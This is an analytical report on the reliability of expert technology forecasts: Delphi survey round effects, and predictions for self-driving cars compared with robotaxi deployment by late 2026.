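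Respondents also expressed less doubt in the second round. On the technical question, 12% of the "don't know" answers and 8% of the "will not happen" answers became "will happen". Only about 0.1% of the "will happen" answers moved to each of the other two categories. Few topics lost a large share of their "will not happen" answers, so the shift mostly affected the undecided. Still, organisers should be wary of losing "will not happen" answers, because the topics that many of the 1971 panellists thought would never happen rarely came true.

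### Whether later dates were better dates

Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds with each other, not with actual events. If forecast deployment dates are usually too early, as the stricter reading of the older Japanese surveys suggests, the tenth panel moved its dates in the right direction by making them later in the second round. Yokoo and Koshiba note that earlier panels had also tended to do this.

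But the panel's forecasts changed little between rounds. About a fifth of them changed, typically by two or three years, so the average change across all topics was well under a year. When Japan's 1997 survey repeated forecasts from 1992, the predicted dates were on average more than six years later. Experts evidently changed their minds much more after five years of events than after a month with each other's answers.

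Later dates can also make a panel look worse on one measure and better on another. Suppose a panel forecasts in the first round that three technologies will arrive in 2008, then moves all three dates to 2011 in the second round. One technology arrives in 2008, and the other two have still not arrived by the end of 2026. If an auditor accepts any forecast that is within two years, the first round has one correct forecast and the second has none, because 2011 is three years too late for the first technology. Yet the average error falls from at least 12 years to at least 11, because the forecasts for the other two technologies are each three years closer.

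Something similar could have happened with the transport topics. The technologies that had arrived by the time of the audit were the least likely to have had forecast dates that were far too early, so moving those dates later could easily have turned a hit into a miss. Forecasts that were decades too early would have remained misses even if moved later. This is speculation without the rule Niyazov and colleagues used, but it is a reason to report timing errors as well as hit rates.

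The tenth survey now allows a better test. In the first round, 865 of the 931 topics with usable dates had a median technical date of 2025 or earlier, and those dates have passed. An auditor could score both rounds on the same topics, using only the people who took part in both. This would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of losing panellists.

### Surveys where the second round increased disagreement

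Results from other national surveys appear to contradict those of the tenth Japanese survey. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, analysed five surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia. Ratings of a topic's importance shifted systematically between the rounds, and in most cases the variance of the experts' judgements rose in the second round. They concluded that the second round introduces a bias and generally does not bring opinions closer together.

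The question probably explains part of the difference. In the tenth survey, experts left 96% of their importance ratings unchanged, and the average rating stayed nearly the same on 98% of topics. The few experts who changed their ratings tended to raise them: 12% of the "low" ratings became "high", while only 1% of the "very high" ratings fell to "high". The tenth survey therefore also contains a small systematic shift, which is easy to miss in the averages.

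Such a shift can increase the variance by itself. Suppose 90 of 100 experts rate a topic 3 out of 4 and the other ten rate it 4, which gives a variance of 0.09. If 15 of the 90 then raise their rating to 4, the variance roughly doubles, to 0.19. The panel now agrees less, even though everyone who changed their rating moved in the same direction.

Self-interest is one possible cause. *Self Interest and Scientists* (2016), a conference abstract about Russian and Japanese experts, reports that in some circumstances their answers changed over time in ways that consistently favoured their personal interests. Importance ratings can influence which fields receive funding, so a researcher who sees a rival field rated highly has a reason to raise the rating of their own. Changing a forecast date would influence funding less directly. If specialists raise their ratings for this reason and other panellists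 don't, the two groups' ratings will diverge.

Drop-out can also increase disagreement, even when the remaining experts' answers move closer together. For example, if one expert forecasts 2020, four forecast 2025 and one forecasts 2030, the variance is 8.3. If three of those who said 2025 then leave, and the experts at the two extremes each move a year towards the middle, the remaining answers are 2021, 2025 and 2029, and the variance rises to 10.7.

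This could have happened to some extent in the tenth survey, where the people who stayed had disagreed about dates on more topics than those who left. But even though more than half the panel left, the answers narrowed far more often than they widened. In its earlier surveys, NISTEP kept more than 80% of its panellists for the second round, so drop-out is unlikely to explain much of the change between rounds in those surveys.

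The measure of spread matters too. Yokoo and Koshiba used the interquartile range, which ignores the outer quarters of the answers, while Sokolov and colleagues used the variance, which gives extreme answers a great deal of weight. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented panel of seven:

| Round | Answers | Interquartile range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2020, 2021, 2023, 2025, 2027, 2029, 2030 | 8 years | 12.9 |
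| Second | 2022, 2024, 2025, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2037 | 2 years | 20.5 |

Five of the seven experts moved their estimates towards 2025 and one was already there, but the last moved from 2030 to 2037. The interquartile range would show strong convergence, while the variance would show growing disagreement.

The most likely explanation for the wider spread in importance ratings is that some experts changed their answers and others didn't, since a four-point scale leaves little room for extreme answers to inflate the variance. For dates, the way spread is measured is a more plausible explanation. In its account of the transport study, HSE University also warns that a second round may increase the spread of experts' estimates. If the transport dates did spread out, a few extreme dates could be the reason, but importance ratings and heavy drop-out could not. Researchers could check this by calculating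 both measures for the same people and topics.

### Missing reasons and missing experts

These surveys may be a poor test of what a Delphi survey can do. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, reviewed surveys that had about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 questions. The organisers seldom asked participants to explain their numbers. When they did, there were problems with how they summarised the explanations and presented them to the panel. The numerical summaries shown between rounds also had weaknesses.

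A panellist in such a survey may therefore learn little between rounds beyond where the group stands. In one laboratory experiment, reading other people's reasons led to better revisions, so a panel of twenty people who exchange arguments might still gain from a second round, despite the weak results from national surveys. Those results are more relevant to a government planning another survey of thousands, because they come from surveys of that kind.

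Belton, Cuhls and Wright suspect that politics influences the design, because organisers need to show that many experts took part. Wide participation may help a research plan win support, but it makes a real exchange of reasons harder. In the tenth survey, topics received an average of 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second, and the median was less stable on topics with fewer than 20 second-round answers. Yokoo and Koshiba suggest repeating fewer questions, letting people revise their answers online while the results update, and adding workshops or interviews. Maibakh would replace the usual second round with sessions about the disagreements, treating them "as a resource rather than as noise".

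Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, studied the respondents to Japan's 1992 survey, who included specialists and people with less expertise. They concluded that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. But the 1992 panel had expected most of its topics to happen after 2000, so in 1997 it was too early to check most of the dates.

In its tenth survey, NISTEP tried to attract specialists by letting people choose narrow subfields, but about 60% of the self-ratings of expertise were still "low". Those who left after the first round rated their expertise as "high" slightly more often than those who stayed (16% of the time, compared with 12%), and they tended to give earlier dates. This fits Tichy's finding that people who consider themselves experts are more optimistic. A panel restricted to such people might understand the technology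 better but still forecast its deployment too early.

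## What was forecast for automated vehicles, and by whom

During the 2010s, carmakers, consultants, government agencies and academics published dozens of forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. A few came from expert panels that answered several rounds of questions. Many more came from company announcements, models and one-off questionnaires, and other writers then repeated them. A fair comparison must account for who made each forecast and which stage of deployment and level of automation it referred to.

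### Dates in published research

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues (2023) compiled the fullest collection of forecasts in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They searched four databases for work on automated passenger vehicles in the United States or worldwide, then looked up the forecasts those works cited. They found 67 timelines from 43 sources.

Six of the timelines, published between 1967 and 1997, were for automated highways, which Gordon and Helmer's panel had also considered in 1964. These forecasters typically expected the technology to work within ten years but to take 24 to 35 years to reach the market. The other 61 timelines were for automated vehicles in the modern sense, and nearly all date from after 2010.

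Twenty-seven of those 61 gave a date for commercial availability. The median date was six years ahead, but it varied a good deal with the level of automation.

| SAE level | Forecasts of commercial availability | Median years ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4–9 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 0–9 |
| 4 or 5 (not separated) | 9 | 4 | 0–12 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 | 8–28 |

Quoting six years for a Level 5 car makes the forecasters sound more than twice as optimistic as they were. Six years is also the median of only the optimistic predictions. When a source gave a range, Agrawal and colleagues took the first year as its optimistic prediction. Only seven of the forecasts included a later year, and the median of those later years was ten years ahead. The rest gave a single year, with no range comparable to the interquartile range of a Delphi survey.

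For Level 4, the median forecast was 6.5 years for technical capability and five years for commercial availability. A vehicle can't go on sale before it works, so different forecasters must have had different expectations. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the more cautious ones avoided naming a sale date, which would make the published sale dates too optimistic as a group. But only two sources gave a date for Level 4 capability, so this is weak evidence.

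The remaining 26 forecasts were about market share. According to Agrawal and colleagues, most of those that gave a share of the fleet put it at 10–25% by 2030 and more than 50% by 2050. The 2030 range rests on very few estimates. Only three forecasts in their table give a percentage of the fleet for 2030 itself: 10%, 18.5% and 25–35%. Another gives 20% for 2028.

*Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (Underwood, 2014) reports that Americans had over 250 million registered passenger vehicles in 2009 and were buying about 14 million new ones a year by the early 2010s. Ten percent of that fleet is about 25 million vehicles. If Level 4 cars had gone on sale at the end of 2025, they would have had to make up more than a third of all new cars from 2026 to 2030 to reach that share. A forecast that they will make up even a small share of the fleet by a given date is therefore much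 harder to meet than a forecast that they will be on sale by then.

Forecasts of market share also varied widely. A 2017 forecast was that Level 5 vehicles would provide 95% of travel by 2031, while a 2020 forecast was that they would make up 2–22% of the fleet in 2045.

### What companies promised

Companies gave earlier dates. Agrawal and colleagues collected statements made from 2010 to September 2022 by the main companies working on automated vehicles in the United States, including foreign carmakers, though less systematically than they collected published research. The median forecast was 4.5 years ahead for privately owned cars and 3.5 years ahead for ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries. The median of six statements about when the technology would be ready was 1.5 years ahead.

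| Year | Company | Promise or forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Self-driving cars commercially available | Before 2017 |
| 2015 | Ford | Self-driving cars available in defined areas | 2020 |
| 2016 | BMW | Production of Level 3–5 cars begins | 2021 |
| 2016 | Tesla | Driverless cars commercially available | 2018 |
| 2017 | Cruise | Large-scale commercial launch in cities | 2019 |
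| 2017 | Ford and Argo AI | Level 4 vehicles in production for ride-hailing | 2021 |
| 2019 | Aurora | Self-driving taxis on the road | 2024 |
| 2021 | General Motors | Level 4–5 cars commercially available | 2030 |
| 2022 | Zoox | Technology needed for deployment | 2042 |

Some of these targets were easier to meet than they sound. Agrawal and colleagues use "self-driving" for Level 4 or 5 systems with a safety driver on board, and "driverless" for those without one. In 2016, the head of Renault-Nissan expected self-driving technology by 2020 but driverless technology only by 2025. Ford's 2015 forecast covered the whole industry, so another company's car could have fulfilled it.

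Tesla pushed its target dates back as they approached. In 2016 the company promised driverless cars for 2018, in 2017 Level 5 autonomy for 2019, in 2019 a driverless taxi service for 2020, and in 2021 Level 5 technology by the end of that year. Japan's forecasting panels similarly pushed back their dates for preventing cancer metastasis, but they always put the goal at least fifteen years away. BMW postponed its target and also made it easier. By 2021 it was forecasting a Level 3 car for 2022.

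Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies gave earlier dates than researchers and public bodies. Companies have money at stake, which may bias their forecasts, deliberately or not. Outsiders lack up-to-date information about the technology and rely on how earlier inventions spread. For a transport planner, a company's financial interest is a reason to trust its date less, while its inside knowledge is a reason to trust it more. Not everyone in the industry shared the optimism. In 2018 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving car project), said that Level 5 cars would never exist.

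### Many articles, few original estimates

Agrawal and colleagues read 633 articles and reports in full and found 100 that gave a date for automated passenger vehicles. Most of the 100 repeated someone else's date. Even after tracking down the cited works, the researchers had only 43 sources with original forecasts. A reader of all 100 might have thought that many researchers had independently reached similar conclusions.

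Some of the original forecasts came from non-experts. The forecast that most vehicles would be Level 5 by 2030 came from a study that questioned people through CrowdFlower, a website for paid online tasks. Another, that half the fleet would be Level 5 by 2050, came from a public-opinion survey of 5,000 people. Such answers can show what the public expects, but readers can easily mistake them for informed forecasts when a literature review lists them beside engineers' estimates.

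Details of a forecast can also change when later papers cite it. In *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, a study of pedestrians and automated vehicles, Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) describe a survey by Underwood as covering "the opinions of 217 experts". Underwood's expert panel had 20 members. The 217 were symposium attendees who answered the same questions after seeing the panel's results, and only about 30% of the symposium respondents called themselves experts in automated vehicles. The paper cites the survey for its findings on legal liability and safety, not for its dates.

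The same paper repeats a forecast by the transport analyst Todd Litman that automated vehicles would make up 50% of sales and 40% of all vehicles by 2040. It warns that such predictions are unreliable because they extrapolate from older technologies.

### Underwood's three-round survey

The University of Michigan-Dearborn ran Underwood's survey as a proper Delphi over about a year. The organisers asked a handful of recognised specialists to name the top experts in the field, then asked those experts for further names. They recruited 23 people with an average of 11 years' experience in vehicle research and development. Three dropped out in the first round, and the other 20 completed all three rounds.

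The first questionnaire asked for preliminary forecasts and expectations about technology and society. The second showed the panel its first-round results and asked about dates again, along with priorities for research and policy. The third asked about new issues and restated the forecasts using the SAE levels. The first two had mostly used the US road safety regulator's scale, whose highest level was 4. Because the definitions changed between rounds, comparing the first and last medians wouldn't show how the feedback affected the forecasts.

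The dates are for market introduction, meaning commercial availability. The first four dates below come from the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) and are the years by which more than half the panel expected each system. The last comes from the summary in Underwood's own report.

| System | SAE level | Expected on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttles in pedestrian zones | 4 | 2018 |
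| Freeway driving, with the car able to stop safely by itself | 4 | 2020 |
| Truck platoons with a driver in each truck | 4 | 2020 |
| Driving on some city streets as well as highways | 4 | 2025 |
| Driving anywhere, including as a taxi | 5 | At least 15 years away |

The panel agreed much more about the near dates than the distant ones. The middle half of the answers spanned two years for the shuttle and for Level 3 freeway driving, but ten years for full automation. Almost nobody answered "never" for any of the systems, which surprised Underwood. Such answers had been a useful warning about particular topics in Japan's 1971 survey.

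Underwood used a robotic taxi as the example of Level 5, a vehicle that can handle any road without a human driver. The Level 4 city system was a car that drove itself in some areas and left the driving elsewhere to its owner. A driverless taxi that stays within part of one city matches neither description exactly. It could be compared with the 2025 forecast for Level 4 because of its level of automation, or with the later forecast for Level 5 because it is a taxi. The choice could change the timing error by several years.

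The panel consisted mainly of engineers and researchers from the car industry, although the organisers also looked for people who knew about policy and business planning. The panel was better placed to judge whether a sensor would work than to judge when an insurer or a state legislature would be ready. Its members also had access to the industry's plans. Underwood's report includes a chart of carmakers' announcements in which several highway-driving systems arrive between 2018 and 2020, so the panel's date of 2020 for freeway driving may partly repeat what the companies had already said.

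Underwood turned the results into a single "most likely" scenario running to 2040, reasoning that the forecasts for the first decade varied only modestly. The intended readers were officials in state transport departments and metropolitan planning bodies. The scenario set out the next 25 years in order, from freeway driving to full automation, with variations in timing included only where Underwood thought them relevant. The experiments on judged probability suggest that a single detailed story like this may make readers more confident than the survey justifies.

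The university's press release went further than the panel by stating that automated freeway driving would "become common in the next decade", although all four dates it listed were for market introduction. WardsAuto (2014) then reported Underwood telling an industry conference that "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems". If that included city driving, the date was five years earlier than the panel's forecast.

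### Surveys and roadmaps without repeated rounds

After the Delphi, Underwood gave the questions to two large audiences to confirm that the panel's views represented those of the wider profession. At the symposium in San Francisco in July 2014, 217 of about 560 attendees answered. (Another passage in the report says 228 answered, and WardsAuto says 260.) At a conference of automotive engineers in Detroit that October, 157 people answered.

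Both audiences saw the panel's answers before giving their own, so their agreement is poor confirmation. The surveys resemble the second round of a Delphi, except that most respondents had not answered a first round. Those who were unsure of a date had good reason to stay close to the experts' date. Underwood would have had a stronger test if half of each audience had received the questions without the results.

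Staff at the Center for Automotive Research wrote the *Technology Roadmap White Paper* (2019) from their own research and existing industry reports, then had a group of specialists check the conclusions. The paper updated a 2017 roadmap and received money from Michigan's economic development agency. Reviewers can correct mistakes in a draft, but they don't make independent estimates that could be averaged. If the industry reports share a bias, the reviewers have to notice it themselves.

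The University of California, Davis surveyed 40 people from government, non-profit organisations and the car and technology industries. LeSage reports in *Transportation Experts Think Electric, Automated, and Shared Rides Will Soon Reach Wide Adoption* that the respondents expected electric, automated and shared travel to have a "solid footing" by 2040. "Solid footing" could mean a service in thirty cities or half of all journeys. The forecast also combines three developments that could progress at different rates, since electric cars might be everywhere by 2040 while few people share rides.

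### How the European scenarios moved the dates

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 sources in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* and found that those published before 2019 were more optimistic about Level 4 and 5 vehicles than recent ones. Optimistic sources expected Level 4 vehicles by 2025 and Level 5 by the mid-2030s, while sceptics thought Level 5 unlikely before 2050. By 2023, Litman was forecasting that automated vehicles would first go on sale at high prices between 2030 and 2040 and become widespread only after 2045. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecast that 40% of all vehicles would be automated by 2040.

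Duboz and colleagues, most of whom work for the European Commission's research centre, wrote slow, baseline and fast scenarios for new passenger cars in the European Union and Britain. They drew up a baseline from dates in the literature, then showed it to seven experts in separate online interviews of 25 to 40 minutes in May and June 2023. Each expert later checked a written summary of their interview, but the experts did not meet as a group or have a second round in which to respond to one another.

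The dates are for an early point in market share, the year in which each level reaches 1% of new registrations.

| Level | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 4 | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 5 | After 2050 | 2045 (2040 before the interviews) | 2035 |

Of these dates, only the Level 5 baseline changed after the interviews. Five of the seven experts had said that Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, and some called it "utopic". A more optimistic expert suggested 2045, which became the new baseline. A Delphi panel with these views would have given a median answer of "after 2050". The researchers' choice may be defensible, since seven people are a small sample, but the baseline is clearly not the experts' consensus. The fast scenario kept its date of 2035, which most of the experts would presumably have rejected.

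The final baseline also kept two nearer-term figures from the draft that experts had disagreed with in interviews. One expert thought Level 2 cars would make up 25–30% of new registrations in 2025, not the 39% in the draft. Another didn't expect Level 3 to reach 1% before 2030.

To fill in the years between these fixed points, Duboz and colleagues used the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads. It assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers have influenced them. If N̄ is the number of people who will eventually buy, and N of them have already done so, the number buying in the next period is

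n = (p + qN/N̄)(N̄ − N)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who hasn't bought yet will do so now, and the second is how many such people are left. The parameter p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. In an invented market of 100 million eventual buyers, with p at 0.002, as in the scenarios, and q at 0.4, 200,000 people buy in the first year. Sales rise to about 10 million a year by the time half the market has bought, then slow as buyers run out.

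Researchers can normally estimate q from past sales, but Level 4 and 5 cars had none. Duboz and colleagues instead adjusted q until the curve passed through the dates and shares they had taken from the literature. The model therefore gives the forecast a plausible shape but doesn't predict whether Level 4 cars will reach 1% of sales in 2030 or 2040, because that date is one of its inputs.

Some of those dates came from forecasts that other reviews had already included. At least five of the 28 sources also appear in the market-share table of Agrawal and colleagues' review, which is one of the 28. The European scenarios are therefore based partly on reused American forecasts from the 2010s, adjusted using seven interviews.

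Even so, the scenarios are more cautious than earlier work from the same research centre, with lower uptake and lower costs for the higher levels of automation. These changes, along with slower assumed growth in car sales, reduced the estimate of the most that automation might add to the European economy between 2020 and 2050 from €3.6 trillion to €2.6 trillion. Changing an assumed date by a few years can therefore considerably alter the economic case for a policy.

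Underwood's panel forecast that a Level 4 city system would first be sold in the United States in 2025, while the European baseline of 2035 is for Level 4 reaching 1% of new cars. The difference between the dates therefore doesn't show that experts had moved Level 4 back ten years. Robotaxis also complicate the comparison, because the more optimistic interviewees expected Level 4 to appear around 2030 in taxis, shuttles and freight, and a few thousand taxis would be a tiny share of the new cars sold in Europe.

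### The Wharton forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these problems by asking narrow questions with near deadlines. Starting in 2016, the Wharton business school ran a series of tournaments on vehicles with Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research project. Anyone could enter, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. The company then scored their forecasts against what happened.

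The first tournament attracted 1,530 people and had 13 questions, four of them on automated vehicles. The Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What's Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* reports that three of the four resolved in ways that pointed to rapid progress. The fourth was whether Google would announce public testing of its fully autonomous vehicles before 2017. The announcement came on 25 April 2017, so the answer was "no", although a miss of less than four months would count as a great success for any of the panels.

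The second tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 forecasters and 17 questions, eight of them on automated vehicles. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes how the crowd's probability changed on each question.

| Event and deadline | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber settles or loses Waymo's trade-secrets case by July 2018 | About 75% for most of the period | Yes |
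| US law allows more vehicles without human controls by January 2018 | About 30% at first, then falling to zero | No |
| General Motors tests an automated car in New York City by April 2018 | 70% until the end of 2017, then falling to zero | No |
| Waymo opens a driverless service to the public by July 2018 | 75% at first, 15% at the end | Yes |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the crowd did quite well, because its final forecasts favored the correct outcome on 15 of the 17 questions. That is a lenient standard, since a question gets easier as its deadline approaches. Three months before the New York deadline, the crowd still gave a 70% probability to a test that never took place, which is a Brier score of 0.49. The crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions about automated vehicles, and later became more pessimistic on five of those six. Most of these forecasters weren't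 selling automated vehicles, so a financial stake can't be the only reason for early optimism. They had an advantage over a Delphi panel because they could watch events for months and revise their forecasts.

The Waymo question was the crowd's clearest failure. Its final forecast of 15% had a Brier score of 0.72, whereas its opening forecast of 75% would have scored 0.06. But the answer was "yes" only because, under the question's generous rules, rides by members of Waymo's Early Rider programme in cars with nobody in the driver's seat counted as "open to the public". Waymo didn't open its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public until October 2020. Under a stricter rule the answer would have been "no", and the 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

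The 15% also hides a split among the forecasters. Nearly everyone who forecast in 2018 was more than 80% sure of their answer, with more expecting "no" than "yes". A policymaker who saw only the combined figure might have thought the forecasters agreed that the launch was unlikely. Delphi medians can mislead in the same way.

There is some evidence that the best forecasters had real skill. Three of the top ten in the second tournament had also been in the top ten in the first, although only 9% of the participants had taken part in both. *Peering into a crystal ball* (Kapoor and Wilde, 2023), a later analysis of tournaments from 2016 to 2019, found that accuracy depended on how people revised their forecasts, regardless of experience or expertise. Those who took in new information without discarding what they already knew were more accurate than those who never updated or who overreacted to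 news.

This way of updating helped less when uncertainty was high, as it is for most long-range forecasts. It also depends on new information, and little arrives between Delphi rounds a month apart. For a date ten years away, asking the same panel again every year might be more useful.

The tournaments also turned company promises into testable claims. General Motors had said it would launch an automated ride-hailing service in 2019. In December 2018, Good Judgment Open asked *Before 1 January 2020, will General Motors launch a ride-hailing service* (2018), and specified that a service with pre-registered riders would count but one on a fixed route would not. Few of the forecasts from panels or companies were this precise.

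The tournaments' drawback is their short horizon. Organizers tried to extend it in later editions, and the Program on Vehicle and Mobility Innovation's *Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* describes a long-term tournament, run alongside the 2020 one, with questions that resolved by the end of 2022. Two years is still short compared with the ten or fifteen years covered by Underwood's panel. The tournaments therefore show how well a crowd follows an industry from month to month, but not whether it would have forecast 2030 better than the panels.

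### Christiano's bets on ten cities

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen such bets. He lost them and wrote a review of what had gone wrong (Christiano, 2023).

He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. His main argument was that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too readily from current limitations. Looking back, he thinks 30–40% would have been reasonable on the same evidence. Ten cities is a lot, and he had underestimated the gap between a system that is "pretty good" and one that is good enough to deploy.

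Christiano also thinks that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A forecast of 10% would have had a better Brier score (0.01, compared with 0.12 for 35% and 0.36 for his actual forecast), but on any single question that resolves "no", the lowest probability scores best, even if it was a reckless guess. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether his 60% or his critics' doubts were better judged.

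His account suggests that experts were less optimistic about self-driving cars than is usually thought. Almost everyone he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and to the three people who worked on the technology it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. He spoke to people he happened to know or meet, so this was not a survey, but their views are consistent with those of Underwood's panel. Panel members who expected the first city system to go on sale in 2025 are unlikely to have given even odds to services in ten cities two years earlier.

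The experts may have expected automated vehicles later than the dates in circulation. A company can announce its most hopeful date, a journalist can report it without a probability, and an academic can cite the journalist. Engineers who privately think the date is unrealistic usually publish nothing.

When a reader asked for a new forecast, Christiano said he would take the same even-odds bet for July 2028. His median estimate for a public service in ten of the 50 largest US cities was around the start of 2026, about two and a half years away. Requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city added about a year. He had lengthened both estimates within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the estimates were.

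## Automated vehicles on the road by late 2026, and how the forecasts score

By late 2026, people could hail driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities, several Chinese cities and parts of the Gulf, but private buyers still could not get a comparable car. How well the forecasts of the 2010s score depends largely on whether the scorer checks them against the availability of driverless taxis or of driverless cars for private buyers.

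### Who runs driverless taxis, and where

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public on 8 October 2020, then took more than five years to reach ten cities. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February 2026, and operated in 15 US cities by the end of October. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars giving more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day.

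The number of cities grew much faster than the number of rides because Waymo starts small in each new place. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, about 50 in Houston and only dozens in Denver. The two Californian areas therefore had more than half the cars. Service areas are also still growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in five areas within one week in October.

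It is also hard to say exactly when a city gets a public service. In early September, Waymo was gradually admitting people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa who had signed up for access (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). San Diego and Tampa, along with San Antonio, opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A forecast that specified "available to the public" could resolve at either point.

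| Operator | Where | Robotaxis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US cities | About 4,000 | Over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | 30 cities, including test sites | No current figure | 34 million km in the third quarter |
| Pony.ai | Chinese cities, with a trial in Zagreb | 2,768 | Fare revenue up almost 400% in a year |
| WeRide | China, the Gulf, Singapore and Zurich | Over 2,300 | 21 rides per car per day in China |

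The Chinese figures are harder to compare. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, gives the distance Apollo Go drove in the third quarter but not its rides or vehicles. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where it is still testing. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone that quarter, about one and a half times Apollo Go's distance everywhere. The counts for Pony.ai and WeRide come from their quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026) and *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (WeRide, 2026). Pony.ai's results also report that the driverless trial in Zagreb carries only invited passengers. A company's robotaxi fleet may include cars that are still on trial or have staff on board, so the totals are upper limits on the number of cars in driverless public service.

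Two other American companies run much smaller services. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the car, and Stumpf describes its service as nowhere near Waymo's scale. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, offering free rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel.

Private cars have advanced less. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022. These systems let drivers look away from the road only in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 driving systems to carmakers, but that total combines Level 3 systems with advanced Level 2 systems, which require drivers to keep watching the road. No carmaker appears to sell a Level 4 car to the general public.

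### How far the fleet is from 10%

Waymo's 4,000 cars make up about 0.0016% of the more than 250 million passenger vehicles in the United States. Adding Tesla's and Zoox's vehicles would barely change this share.

Even the low end of the 10–25% share often forecast for 2030 would require 25 million vehicles, or 6,250 times Waymo's present fleet. To reach that number in the four years after the end of 2026, the fleet would have to grow almost ninefold every year, doubling about every four months.

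If the number of automated cars doubled every year from 4,000, it would reach only 64,000 in 2030, or 0.03% of the fleet, and would not reach 25 million until 2039, nine years after the forecast date. Stumpf reports that Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it succeeds and then doubles that number each year, it will have 160,000 cars in 2030, still under 0.1% of the fleet.

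Even yearly doubling may be hard to sustain. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses third-quarter figures from California's regulator, which publishes the best data on a mature market. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the quarter, though, rides fell 3% from the previous quarter while miles driven rose 18%. Expansion into new cities may make up for slower growth in old ones, but Waymo would eventually have to saturate many cities at once to reach a tenth of the national fleet.

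Manufacturing would also limit growth. Putting 25 million automated vehicles on the road in the four years from January 2027 would take about 45% of all new-car sales. The 2030 forecasts aren't due yet, but they have almost no chance of coming true.

### Scores by stage of deployment

In the table, negative errors are early arrivals, and "at least" marks an event that had still not happened by late 2026.

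| Stage | Forecast | Due | What happened | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Renault-Nissan, 2016: driverless technology | 2025 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | −5 |
| Technical capability | Tesla, 2017: Level 5 | 2019 | Not yet | At least +7 |
| First commercial service | Ford, 2015: self-driving cars in defined areas, from any company | 2020 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | 0 |
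| First commercial service | Underwood's panel, 2014: Level 4 on some city streets | 2025 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | −5 |
| First commercial service | Underwood's panel, 2014: Level 4 on freeways | 2020 | Waymo's freeway rides, 2025 | +5 |
| Service in many cities | Even-odds bet, 2016: ten US cities | 2023 | Waymo, 2026 | +3 |
| Service in many cities | Cruise, 2017: its own large-scale launch | 2019 | General Motors closed the service | Never happened |
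| Cars for private sale | Mercedes-Benz, 2018: Level 3 | 2020 | On sale in Germany, 2022 | +2 |
| Cars for private sale | Underwood's panel, 2014: Level 4 on freeways | 2020 | Not yet | At least +6 |
| Cars for private sale | Underwood's panel, 2014: Level 4 on some city streets | 2025 | Not yet | At least +1 |
| Cars for private sale | Google, 2012: self-driving cars | 2016 | Not yet | At least +10 |
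| Share of fleet | Published forecast, 2018: 10% | 2022 | About 0.002% | At least +4 |
| Share of fleet | Published range: 10–25% | 2030 | Not due | Open |

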